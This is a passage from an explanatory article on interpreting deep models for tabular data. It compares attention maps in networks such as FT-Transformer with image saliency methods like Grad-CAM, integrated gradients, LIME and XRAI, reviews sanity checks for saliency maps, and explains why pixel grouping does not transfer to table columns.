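# Interpreting deep models on tabular data: saliency maps, feature attribution and attention maps

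## Tables, images and the neural networks that read them

Tabular data has one case per row and one variable per column. Hospitals keep patient records in this form, and banks keep loan applications in it. *Deep Neural Networks and Tabular Data*, a survey by Borisov, Leemann and colleagues (2022), calls it the most commonly used form of data. A machine-learning model for a table learns to predict one column, called the target, from the others. The target might be whether a loan applicant will default. Interpretability researchers try to work out how such a model gets from the other columns to its prediction. Engineers want to know this for debugging and auditing. Borisov and colleagues also cite data protection law in the European Union and California, which they read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

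A table of loan applicants might have four columns for age, income, job type and debt. One row might describe a 30-year-old nurse who earns 40,000 dollars a year and owes 12,000 dollars. A model turns the four values in her row into a probability of default.

A photograph of the same applicant is a grid of pixels, and every pixel holds the same kind of measurement, the brightness of a colour at one spot. Position matters because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing, so shuffling the pixels destroys the picture. The bank can reorder the columns of its table without losing any information. Its columns also have no common unit. Age is in years, debt is in dollars, and job type is a name with no numerical order. Borisov and colleagues call images, sound and text homogeneous and tables heterogeneous for this reason. They add that links between columns tend to be weaker and less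 regular than links between neighbouring pixels, so a network has to learn from scratch which columns are related. One column can also matter far more than one pixel. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog takes coordinated changes to many pixels, but changing the job column from "nurse" to "unemployed" might be enough to flip the loan decision.

The usual explanation for an image classifier's output is a saliency map, a heat map that highlights the groups of pixels that mattered. Borisov and colleagues observed in 2021 that users of tabular data also want to see how the variables relate to each other, for instance whether debt weighs more heavily when income is low. Attention maps seemed to offer this by design. Transformers, a family of neural networks, compute these grids of weights while making a prediction, and each weight links one column to another. Whether a weight shows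 how two columns relate depends on what the network does with it afterwards.

### From a row to a prediction

FT-Transformer is the simplest network to learn the mechanism from. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) built it in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* by making only a few changes to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

A transformer works on tokens, which are vectors (lists of numbers) of equal length. In a language model a token stands for a word or a piece of one. In FT-Transformer it stands for the applicant's value in one column. For a numerical column the network learns two vectors, a weight vector *w* and a bias vector *b*, and computes

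token = *b* + *x* · *w*

where *x* is the value after preprocessing. By default that preprocessing is a quantile transformation, so the applicant's age enters as a figure that reflects where 30 falls among all the ages in the table. For a categorical column such as job type the network keeps a lookup table with one learned vector per category, and the token is the bias plus the vector for "nurse". Numbering the jobs 1, 2, 3 would have been simpler, but it would impose an order that the jobs do not have.

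The bias matters because without it, every numerical column with a preprocessed value of zero would produce the same token, a vector of zeros, and the network could not distinguish a middling age from a middling debt. Performance dropped when Gorishniy and colleagues removed the biases.

The network then adds a fifth token, written [CLS] (for "classification"), which doesn't correspond to any column and starts out the same for every applicant. The network uses it to gather information from our applicant's other four tokens.

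Next comes attention, the step that mixes them. The network multiplies each token by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors, which go by the names query, key and value. Stacking the five queries gives a matrix Q, and the keys and values give K and V in the same way. The output of the step is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. It is easiest to read from the inside out. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, 25 numbers for five tokens. Dividing by √d stops these numbers from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax function then works along each row of the grid: it raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the row's total, which leaves five positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the attention weights, and the five-by-five grid of them is the attention map. The final multiplication by V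 gives each token a weighted average of the five value vectors.

Suppose, for example, that the query of [CLS] has a scaled dot product of 2 with the key for income, 1 with the key for debt, and 0 with the keys for age, job type and [CLS] itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and three 1s, which add up to 13.11. Income therefore gets a weight of 0.56, debt 0.21, and the other three a little under 0.08 each. Each weight multiplies a value vector, and a long value vector with a weight of 0.08 can change the result more than a short one with a weight of 0.56, so we can't conclude from these weights that income accounts for 56% of the decision.

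Each layer of the network runs several of these calculations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer combines their outputs, adds the result to the tokens it started from, and passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network. The next layer repeats the procedure on the new tokens. By then the token in the income position no longer represents income alone, because the first layer has mixed in information from debt, age and job type. Each head produces its own map, so a network with three layers of eight heads produces 24 maps for a single applicant, and anyone who wants one picture has to choose among them or average them.

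After the last layer, the network uses only the [CLS] token's vector. It normalises this vector, sets the negative entries to zero and takes a weighted sum, which gives the score for default. The four column tokens affect the prediction only through the information the layers have added from them to [CLS].

FT-Transformer processes each row separately, so its attention maps can link columns within a row but can't link different applicants. Each map has one row and one column per token, so computation grows with the square of the number of table columns, which Gorishniy and colleagues list as an obstacle for very wide tables.

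Other attention-based networks arrange things differently:

- TabNet (2019) has no token-to-token map; it proceeds in steps, and at each step a learned mask picks out the columns that the next part of the network will process.
- TabTransformer (2020) applies attention to the categorical columns only and attaches the numerical ones afterwards, so the map for our applicant would contain her job type and nothing else.
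- SAINT (2021) adds attention between rows, which lets the representation of one applicant draw on similar applicants.
- The TabPFN family, which began in 2022, consists of networks that their makers train in advance on large numbers of artificial tables, and which then take the labelled rows of a new table as input and predict the remaining rows without any further training.

Pretrained networks like TabPFN are called tabular foundation models. The first version of TabPFN supported up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the September 2026 version supports up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by its developer, Prior Labs.

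### Neural networks against trees

For about two decades the standard tool for tables was the gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a collection of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Borisov and colleagues tested eleven deep learning approaches against traditional methods on five tables and found that the tree ensembles still mostly performed better. They suggested that progress on deep models for tables was stagnating. Gorishniy and colleagues found more mixed results on eleven tables. FT-Transformer was the best deep network on most of them, but well-tuned tree ensembles were clearly better on some, including California house prices and Adult, a widely used census table. They concluded that neither kind of model was universally better, and admitted that their choice of tables slightly favored problems that suit deep networks.

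Those verdicts no longer hold, at least for ordinary tables. TabArena, a public leaderboard, compares models on 51 tables and rates them by Elo, the system used to rank chess players. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that every size of NVIDIA's pretrained model scores more than 300 Elo points above the strongest tuned trees and the strongest networks trained separately on each table. On the usual Elo scale, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of pairings. NVIDIA is reporting on its own product, but a competitor's paper supports the claim. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), whose own model came eleventh, reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. NVIDIA's largest model is first out of 99, and the best tree ensemble, a tuned version of the LightGBM library, is 25th. RealMLP, a conventional network that needs training on each table,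 also ranks above the trees, in 21st place.

The lead is less secure on harder data. TabArena splits each table at random into training and test rows, so the test applicants resemble the training applicants. A bank that opens in a new country can't rely on that resemblance. In *Beyond IID* (June 2026), Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues assembled 142 tables, including some with grouped splits, where the test rows come from a country or hospital absent from the training data, and some with temporal splits, where they come from a later period. Pretrained models were competitive or ahead on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but trees and conventional networks were ahead on grouped or larger data. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which if anything makes the results that count against their employer's product more credible.

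Newer models have closed part of the gap. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on the same benchmark, although Prior Labs acknowledges that tuned conventional networks still perform better on grouped, temporal and large tables. NVIDIA's model has since scored slightly higher, but the margins of error overlap. Qu and colleagues likewise report their lowest ranks on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows.

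The other reservation is how much computing pretrained models need. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables. Pretrained models were the most accurate family, but trees and tuned conventional networks often did better when computing time or training resources were limited. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found the same trade-off in forecasting whether firms' earnings would rise or fall. Google's pretrained TabFM was more accurate than the tree models, but several of them were faster.

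A bank with 20,000 past applicants and a stable customer base would now probably get its best predictions from a pretrained transformer, while a bank with millions of rows, or one entering a new market, should still try the older tools. This changes the stakes of the 2021 question, because a bank could often get better accuracy from trees then and do without attention maps, whereas the most accurate models for a mid-sized table now use attention.

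### How to judge an explanation

A local explanation concerns one row, such as why the model refused this nurse, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over the whole table, such as which columns matter across all applicants. The two can differ sharply. For example, job type might make almost no difference to most applicants but still decide the outcome for one who works in a failing industry.

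The most important property here is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation can look convincing without being faithful. If the model refused our applicant because of her age, an explanation attributing the refusal to her debt would be false, but it would satisfy most loan officers. Because plausibility is easy to mistake for faithfulness, researchers use tests that involve the model itself.

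Permutation importance, which goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, is the simplest of these methods. The researcher measures a trained model's accuracy, shuffles one column so that applicants receive one another's incomes, and measures again. If accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, income has an importance of ten percentage points. The method works on any model and gives each column a global score. However, if income and job type carry much the same information, shuffling one of them may barely reduce accuracy because the other remains intact, and both can look unimportant. Shuffling can also create implausible applicants, such as a student with a surgeon's income.

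Researchers often compare two sets of scores using rank correlation, which compares the order of the columns and ignores the size of the scores. It runs from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose permutation importance ranks the columns income, debt, job type, age, and an attention map ranks them debt, income, job type, age. The most common version, Spearman's, takes the difference in rank for each column, squares the differences and adds them up (here 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2), and computes 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. This value is high even though the two rankings disagree about which column comes first. A high value also shows only that an explanation agrees with the chosen reference. If the reference is permutation importance, which is global, the agreement gives little information about any single applicant.

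The deletion test removes inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation scores highest, and tracks how fast the model's accuracy falls. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall faster early on than it would if inputs were removed in random order. The test needs no second set of scores, and it works with scores from attention, gradient methods such as integrated gradients, or Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

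Removing a feature is difficult because a network such as FT-Transformer expects a value in every column, so the researcher has to replace the deleted value with another, called a baseline value. In a photograph, a grey patch is a common choice. For income, the average over all applicants might work, but it is also a real income and so does not clearly represent "no information". Job type has no average, and replacing it with another category gives the applicant a different job.

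## How saliency maps highlight groups of pixels

To make a saliency map, a researcher needs a trained image classifier, one image and one class, such as "tiger cat". The image I has m rows and n columns of pixels, and S_c(I) is the score (or, in some methods, the probability) that the classifier computes for class c. The saliency map M is an m × n grid of numbers, in which M_ij measures how much the pixel in row i and column j matters to S_c(I). Software then draws the grid as a heat map over the image. If the image shows a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" should differ from the map for "boxer".

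There are many kinds of saliency map because researchers disagree about what it means for a pixel to matter. The maps also differ in how they group single pixels into the patches that people see.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest definition comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so that the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

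S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the gradient, and it holds one number for each pixel in each colour channel. The map keeps the largest absolute value across the channels:

M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

where k runs over red, green and blue. A pixel scores high if a small change in its brightness would move the class score a lot. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives the whole map.

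This method scores each pixel separately, so the viewer has to group the bright ones into an object, such as a cat. When Simonyan and colleagues needed whole objects for a localisation contest, they had to add a step. They took the highest-scoring 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the lowest-scoring 30% as samples of the background's, used a segmentation algorithm to divide the picture by colour, and kept the largest connected piece. The boxes they drew around these pieces had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from annotated object locations.

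Gradients can also miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 raised the output to 1.

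Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there", usually a black image. It moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole rise in the output. In general, the attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Programmers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path, and can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′).

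The formula has an awkward consequence. A black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline, so its attribution is exactly zero whatever the network does with it. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show a photograph of a black beetle in which the bright background gets the credit and the middle of the beetle gets none. (Choosing a baseline for a table is harder still.)

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients by deriving it from properties that any attribution should have. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and they prove that each of four sets of axioms singles it out. The axioms make the attributions consistent, but the maps are still grainy, and viewers still have to group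 the pixels themselves.

### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, while those in later layers respond to things like dogs' faces, on a much coarser grid. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) took its saliency map from the last convolutional layer, which still preserves position and responds to parts of objects.

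Grad-CAM first gives each feature map A^k a weight, by averaging the gradient of the class score over the Z cells of the grid:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

M = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose one filter responds to stripes and has a weight of 0.5 for "tiger cat", and another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.3. In a cell on the cat, where the responses are 4 and 1, the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. In a cell on the dog, where the responses are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.9 and the map shows zero.

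Grad-CAM's pixel groups come from the network's spatial layers. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the last convolutional grid is 14 × 14. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and enlarging the grid to full size turns the cells into smooth blobs. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), which used Grad-CAM on a network that recognizes hand signs, reports that such a grid can locate the hand but can't resolve the boundaries of the fingers. The highlighted position is also approximate, because earlier layers mix in information from outside each block.

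Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse map can locate the cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat". To add detail, they multiplied the map by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU. The combined picture, called Guided Grad-CAM, clearly shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears. Guided Grad-CAM failed a basic test two years later, although it looks like a much better explanation than the coarse map.

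### Occlusion and LIME

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes. One can also remove a piece of the picture and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the output at every position p. The saliency of a position is the loss it causes:

M(p) = S_c(I) − S_c(I with a grey square at p)

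Occlusion covers part of an image with a square and records how the network's prediction changes as the square moves. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network predicted "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. The method is easy to understand but slow, because every position needs another run of the network. The researcher also sets the size and shape of the group of pixels in advance, so a square can easily cover parts of different objects, such as half an ear and some grass.

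LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the square with superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It works in three steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the picture into superpixels.
2. LIME makes many copies of the picture, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and records the network's output f(z) for every copy z.
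3. It describes each copy by a list z′ of ones (visible) and zeros (grey), and finds the weights w that minimise Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)², where π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original.

Every pixel in a superpixel receives that superpixel's weight as its saliency score. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, ran LIME with its default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. Fifty superpixels can be kept or removed in about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the weights are estimated from a tiny sample. They can still be informative. When Google's Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have.

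LIME groups pixels entirely in its segmentation step, before it queries the network. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) identifies the default algorithm as Quick-Shift, which joins neighbouring pixels that look alike. This suits photographs, where a change of colour often marks the edge of an object. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines scanned pages, where Quick-Shift works badly because the meaningful parts, such as paragraphs and tables, are all black ink on white paper.

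### XRAI and the case for regions

XRAI combines a segmentation with integrated gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues divide the picture six times, at scales from fine to coarse, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky segmentation. They widen each segment by five pixels to include its edges. They also compute integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline, which gives dark and bright pixels an equal chance. XRAI then builds up a mask, starting from nothing, and at each step adds the segment s with the highest attribution per unit of new area:

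gain(s) = (sum of A_i over the pixels of s outside the mask) / (number of those pixels)

where A_i is the attribution of pixel i. The order in which segments enter the mask is the ranking of the regions.

Summing attributions over a region also makes them more reliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed a function of a two-pixel image that outputs 1 when both pixels have brightness 127 and less than 0.5 everywhere else on a grid of values. Changing either pixel ruins the prediction, so both are essential. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them zero attribution, depending on how the function behaved far from the input, but the sum over the pair was always right. Similarly, in a real photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals contained pixels with positive and negative attributions for "cat", but the total was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

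The XRAI paper compared methods by blurring each picture, sharpening its regions in the order each map ranked them, and measuring how quickly the network's accuracy recovered. On the ResNet-50 network, XRAI scored 0.728 and Grad-CAM 0.727. Integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 0.527, below a plain edge detector at 0.552 and not far above a random ranking at 0.473. The paper introduced this metric itself, and it measured progress by compressed file size because measuring by area would have penalised connected regions. That choice favours methods like XRAI, though the gap between region methods and pixel methods is large.

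Regions are easier to interpret than single pixels because people can recognise their shape and texture. Knowing that the pixel in row 112 and column 87 matters tells a viewer nothing, but the viewer can recognise a few hundred neighbouring pixels from the same object and name them as a snout. XRAI's segments often match what people see as objects, but as Kapishnikov and colleagues say, no part of the algorithm checks for such matches.

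### The parameter-randomisation test

A highlighted patch that a viewer can name may still have little to do with the network. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to test whether a map depends on what the network has learned, without knowing the correct map. The researcher makes a map with the trained network, replaces its learned weights with random numbers, and makes the map again for the same image. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the network has learned.

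They ran the test in two forms. In the cascading form, they randomised the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. For Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this took 17 stages. In the independent form, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps using rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and two measures of visual similarity.

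The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical finding that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain both the attractive detail in its maps and its failure.

When the integrated gradients maps kept the sign of each attribution, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomisation. This happens because the method multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between image and baseline, so with a black baseline, even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the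 picture.

A companion test used a new network trained to memorise shuffled training labels, with similar results. Guided backpropagation, for example, still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

### Replies to the test

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected to a workshop version of the experiment, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In *A Note about* (2018), they pointed out that it compared only absolute values, and that about 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, all of those pixels score zero in both maps, so the two rankings automatically agree on most of the image. Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4, roughly what results from multiplying the same picture by two unrelated sets of random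 numbers. Restoring the signs lowered it to zero. These points answer the numerical criticism well, but they are a weaker defense of the heat maps, because many of them display absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the visual side needed more work.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that saliency methods can fail these checks because of the images used. A digit image contains only the digit, so the correct map highlights the digit, and a map from a random network may do so too. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image paired a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from another group, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the member of the first group. Maps from the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps from a random network highlighted both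 objects. This held for both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. The evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, but it suggests that a method can fail because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that a more careful version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

The most technical reply is from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score on the test's main similarity measure, because two noisy maps have nothing in common, and this gives grainy methods an advantage. They also show that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it working. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after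 randomisation. When they covered the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the network's output better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did, although it does worse than both in the randomisation test. Several of these researchers invented layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that scores poorly under randomisation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their mathematical argument doesn't depend on that. The group recommends using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

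Later users have largely taken that advice. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for instance, runs the test as a complementary check and mentions its known shortcomings.

### Reliability in recent studies

Grad-CAM has continued to pass the randomisation test on newer networks. In the study of Bangla sign language and in *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves, Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform after the researchers randomised the classifier and the last stage of the network.

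Measuring how much the maps change is still a problem. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised every parameter of a vision transformer and compared six kinds of map before and after, including some based on attention weights. The model's built-in maps barely changed by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 out of a possible 1. But their rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 11%, when about 10% would be expected by chance. Smooth maps have high cosine similarity with one another whatever they highlight, so that measure alone would have suggested that the maps didn't depend on the network's parameters.

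Measures of faithfulness have similar weaknesses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that the result of a deletion test depends on the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the true one. The sign-language study compared Grad-CAM with a sharper variant, Grad-CAM++, by hiding everything outside the highlighted area. With the sharper maps, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97.4%. The study judged these maps less faithful because the network used the whole hand, not just the fingers. That may be right, but a map that leaves more of the picture visible will usually preserve more confidence. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) doesn't report the drop in confidence because a 2024 critique found a flaw in that measure.

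Researchers also can't judge a map by checking it against the outline of the object. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* explains, an annotator can mark where the object is, but not what the network relied on. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map will highlight the water and score badly. Maps from larger networks don't consistently score better on this kind of check, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

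Medical researchers have started to build controls into their studies. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, compares each saliency map with a simple filter that finds small bright spots without using a classifier. To test directly whether the classifier relies on the lesion, the audit also fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in score with the drop from filling in same-shaped regions elsewhere.

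### Where and what

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image a model used, not what it used there. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy background, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

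The husky and wolf experiment is one of the best demonstrations that saliency maps are useful. But Ribeiro and colleagues say the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. "Snow" was the students' interpretation, and a map can't distinguish it from "pale pixels near the lower edge" because the highlighted patch is the same in both cases. Testing the classifier on photographs of huskies on white sand could separate the two explanations. They also give a clearer case, a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is everywhere in the picture, so no superpixel can explain the prediction.

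The cue can also be something missing from the picture. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on car photographs that all had a small white square in the top-left corner and cat photographs that had none. On test images without the square, Grad-CAM's brightest point still fell on that corner 92% of the time, against 56% for the gradient map. The network presumably treats a missing square as evidence against "car". Someone who didn't know about the square would see a heat map highlighting an ordinary patch of background.

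A highlighted region may also lack the property the network predicts. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) applied XRAI to a network that predicts whether users will think an item on a phone screen is tappable. The map for a button might highlight the text beside it. The text isn't tappable, but without it the network would probably no longer classify the button as tappable.

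That last example involves a relationship between two parts of the screen, which a saliency map shows only as two bright regions. Sundararajan and colleagues said that their method did not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. For example, suppose one network outputs "wolf" only if it detects both snow and pointed ears, and another outputs "wolf" if it detects either. If we fit a linear formula with a constant term to the four possible combinations of visible and hidden regions, counted equally, both networks get a weight of 0.5 for the snow and 0.5 for the ears. They differ only in the constant, which a heat map doesn't display. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, which would change the numbers, but both regions would still get positive weights in both networks.

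## Why pixel groups do not carry over to table columns

In a saliency map, an algorithm or the viewer groups pixels using the layout of the picture. This is possible with photographs because neighbouring pixels usually belong together, all pixels share a unit, one pixel means little alone, people recognise shapes, and image networks have spatial layers. None of these conditions holds for the loan table.

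### Neighbours

The bank's table lists age, income, job type and debt, in that order. A pixel group is a connected patch, so a group in a table row can only be a run of adjacent columns. A loan officer would probably want to see income and debt together, but they can't form a group without job type, which is between them. If the bank sorts its columns alphabetically, debt and income become adjacent, although nothing about the applicants has changed.

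*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits, using the same shuffle for every image, so that neighbouring pixels were no longer meaningfully related. A convolutional network that reached 99.5% accuracy on normal digits learned more slowly on the shuffled ones and stayed less accurate. A fully connected network, which links every input to every unit in its first layer, did almost equally well on both, and it outperformed the convolutional network on shuffled digits throughout training.

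A fully connected network treats the pixels of a photograph like the columns of a table. If the pixels of a digit were shuffled, the network's saliency scores would be about as informative as before, but a viewer would see scattered dots until someone moved the pixels back. Table columns have no original positions, so a viewer cannot rearrange their scores into a recognizable picture.

Researchers who use convolutional networks on tables have run into this problem. *Permutation-Invariant Tabular Data Synthesis* (2022) found that column order affects convolutional networks that generate artificial tables, and that sorting the columns first can make the output more realistic. *Image Classifiers for Network Intrusions* (2021) turned records of network traffic into thumbnails and classified the attacks. It acknowledges that a convolutional network treats nearby pixels as related, although the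 protocol, service and state columns have no obvious relationship.

### Units, meanings and shapes

Superpixel algorithms join neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which requires a common scale. An age of 30 and a debt of 12,000 dollars can't be compared this way. If the bank standardised its columns, so that each value showed how far an applicant is from the average, age and debt would form a group whenever an applicant was equally far below average in both, so the groups would change from one applicant to the next.

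Units affect the scores as well as the groups. Suppose the predicted probability of default falls by 0.000002 for each extra dollar of income and rises by 0.001 for each extra year of age. The age gradient is then 500 times larger in size than the income gradient. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars, the income gradient becomes −0.002, which is larger in size than the age gradient, although the model makes the same predictions. Integrated gradients avoids this by multiplying by the difference from a baseline. With a baseline applicant who is 40 and earns 50,000 dollars, our 30-year-old nurse who earns 40,000 gets 0.02 for income and −0.01 for age, whichever unit the bank uses for income. Saliency maps for photographs don't have this problem because all pixels have the same unit.

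Groups are also less necessary in a small table, because an applicant can understand that her debt raised the predicted risk, whereas a single pixel means nothing to a viewer. Kapishnikov and colleagues also used regions because the total over a region is more reliable than the scores of its pixels. That reason does apply to tables. If a model refuses only applicants who have both a low income and a high debt, an attribution method may divide the credit between the two columns rather arbitrarily, and their total is safer to interpret than either score. However, a segmentation algorithm can't identify which columns to add up.

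People can't find groups of columns by looking at a wide table, which is where groups would help most. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, point out that the human visual system turns a million pixels into one recognisable object almost instantly, whereas someone reading a row of 500 columns must go through the values one by one. That reader soon exceeds the limit of working memory, which they put at seven items, plus or minus two. Colouring the 500 cells by importance wouldn't solve this, because any shape in the coloured strip would depend on column order. A bar chart of the ten highest importance scores would be more useful.

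Grad-CAM also needs a layer whose units have positions. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit mixes all the columns, so there is no grid on which to draw a heatmap. FT-Transformer keeps one token per column, and a researcher could apply Grad-CAM's weighting to those tokens, but this would give one score per column, with no coarse cells to enlarge into patches. By the last layer, each token also contains information from the other columns.

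Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion compute one score per input, and their formulas work for both pixels and columns. LIME can also treat each column as a piece to keep or remove. Only grouping the scores depends on the layout of a photograph.

### Columns that do belong together

This argument is too strong for tables in which some columns do form a group. Many models can't take job type as a single column, so the bank replaces it with several yes-or-no columns, one for each job. The nurse has a 1 under "nurse" and a 0 in the other job columns. These columns form a group because together they encode job type. Setting only the "nurse" column to 0 would produce an applicant with no job type, so a researcher should remove or replace the whole group. With integrated gradients, the researcher can add up the group's scores, since they are shares of the same total change in the prediction.

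Scientific tables often have many more related columns, such as the genes of one biological pathway or the readings of one sensor. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues, 2026) uses a Parkinson's disease table with 754 measurements of patients' voices, computed with a few families of signal-processing formulas. The Wisconsin breast cancer table gives a mean, a standard error and a worst value for each of several properties of cell nuclei, such as radius, area and texture.

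Groups like these are at least as real as the patches in a photograph, and a researcher can often get them from the table's documentation. But unlike superpixels, they overlap. The worst radius belongs with the other two radius columns, but also with the worst area and the worst texture. Both groupings can be informative. *VG-TIE* (Chushig-Muzo, López-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) ranked these columns by five methods. All five placed the worst values above the means and standard errors, and the top places went to measures of size (perimeter, area and radius). Assigning each column to a single group would have hidden one of these patterns.

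Our four loan columns have no such documentation. Someone might put income and debt together under "finances", but that would be a decision about the English language rather than a finding about the model. (Grouping columns that are correlated is another option, and it has its own problems.)

### Parts of a table

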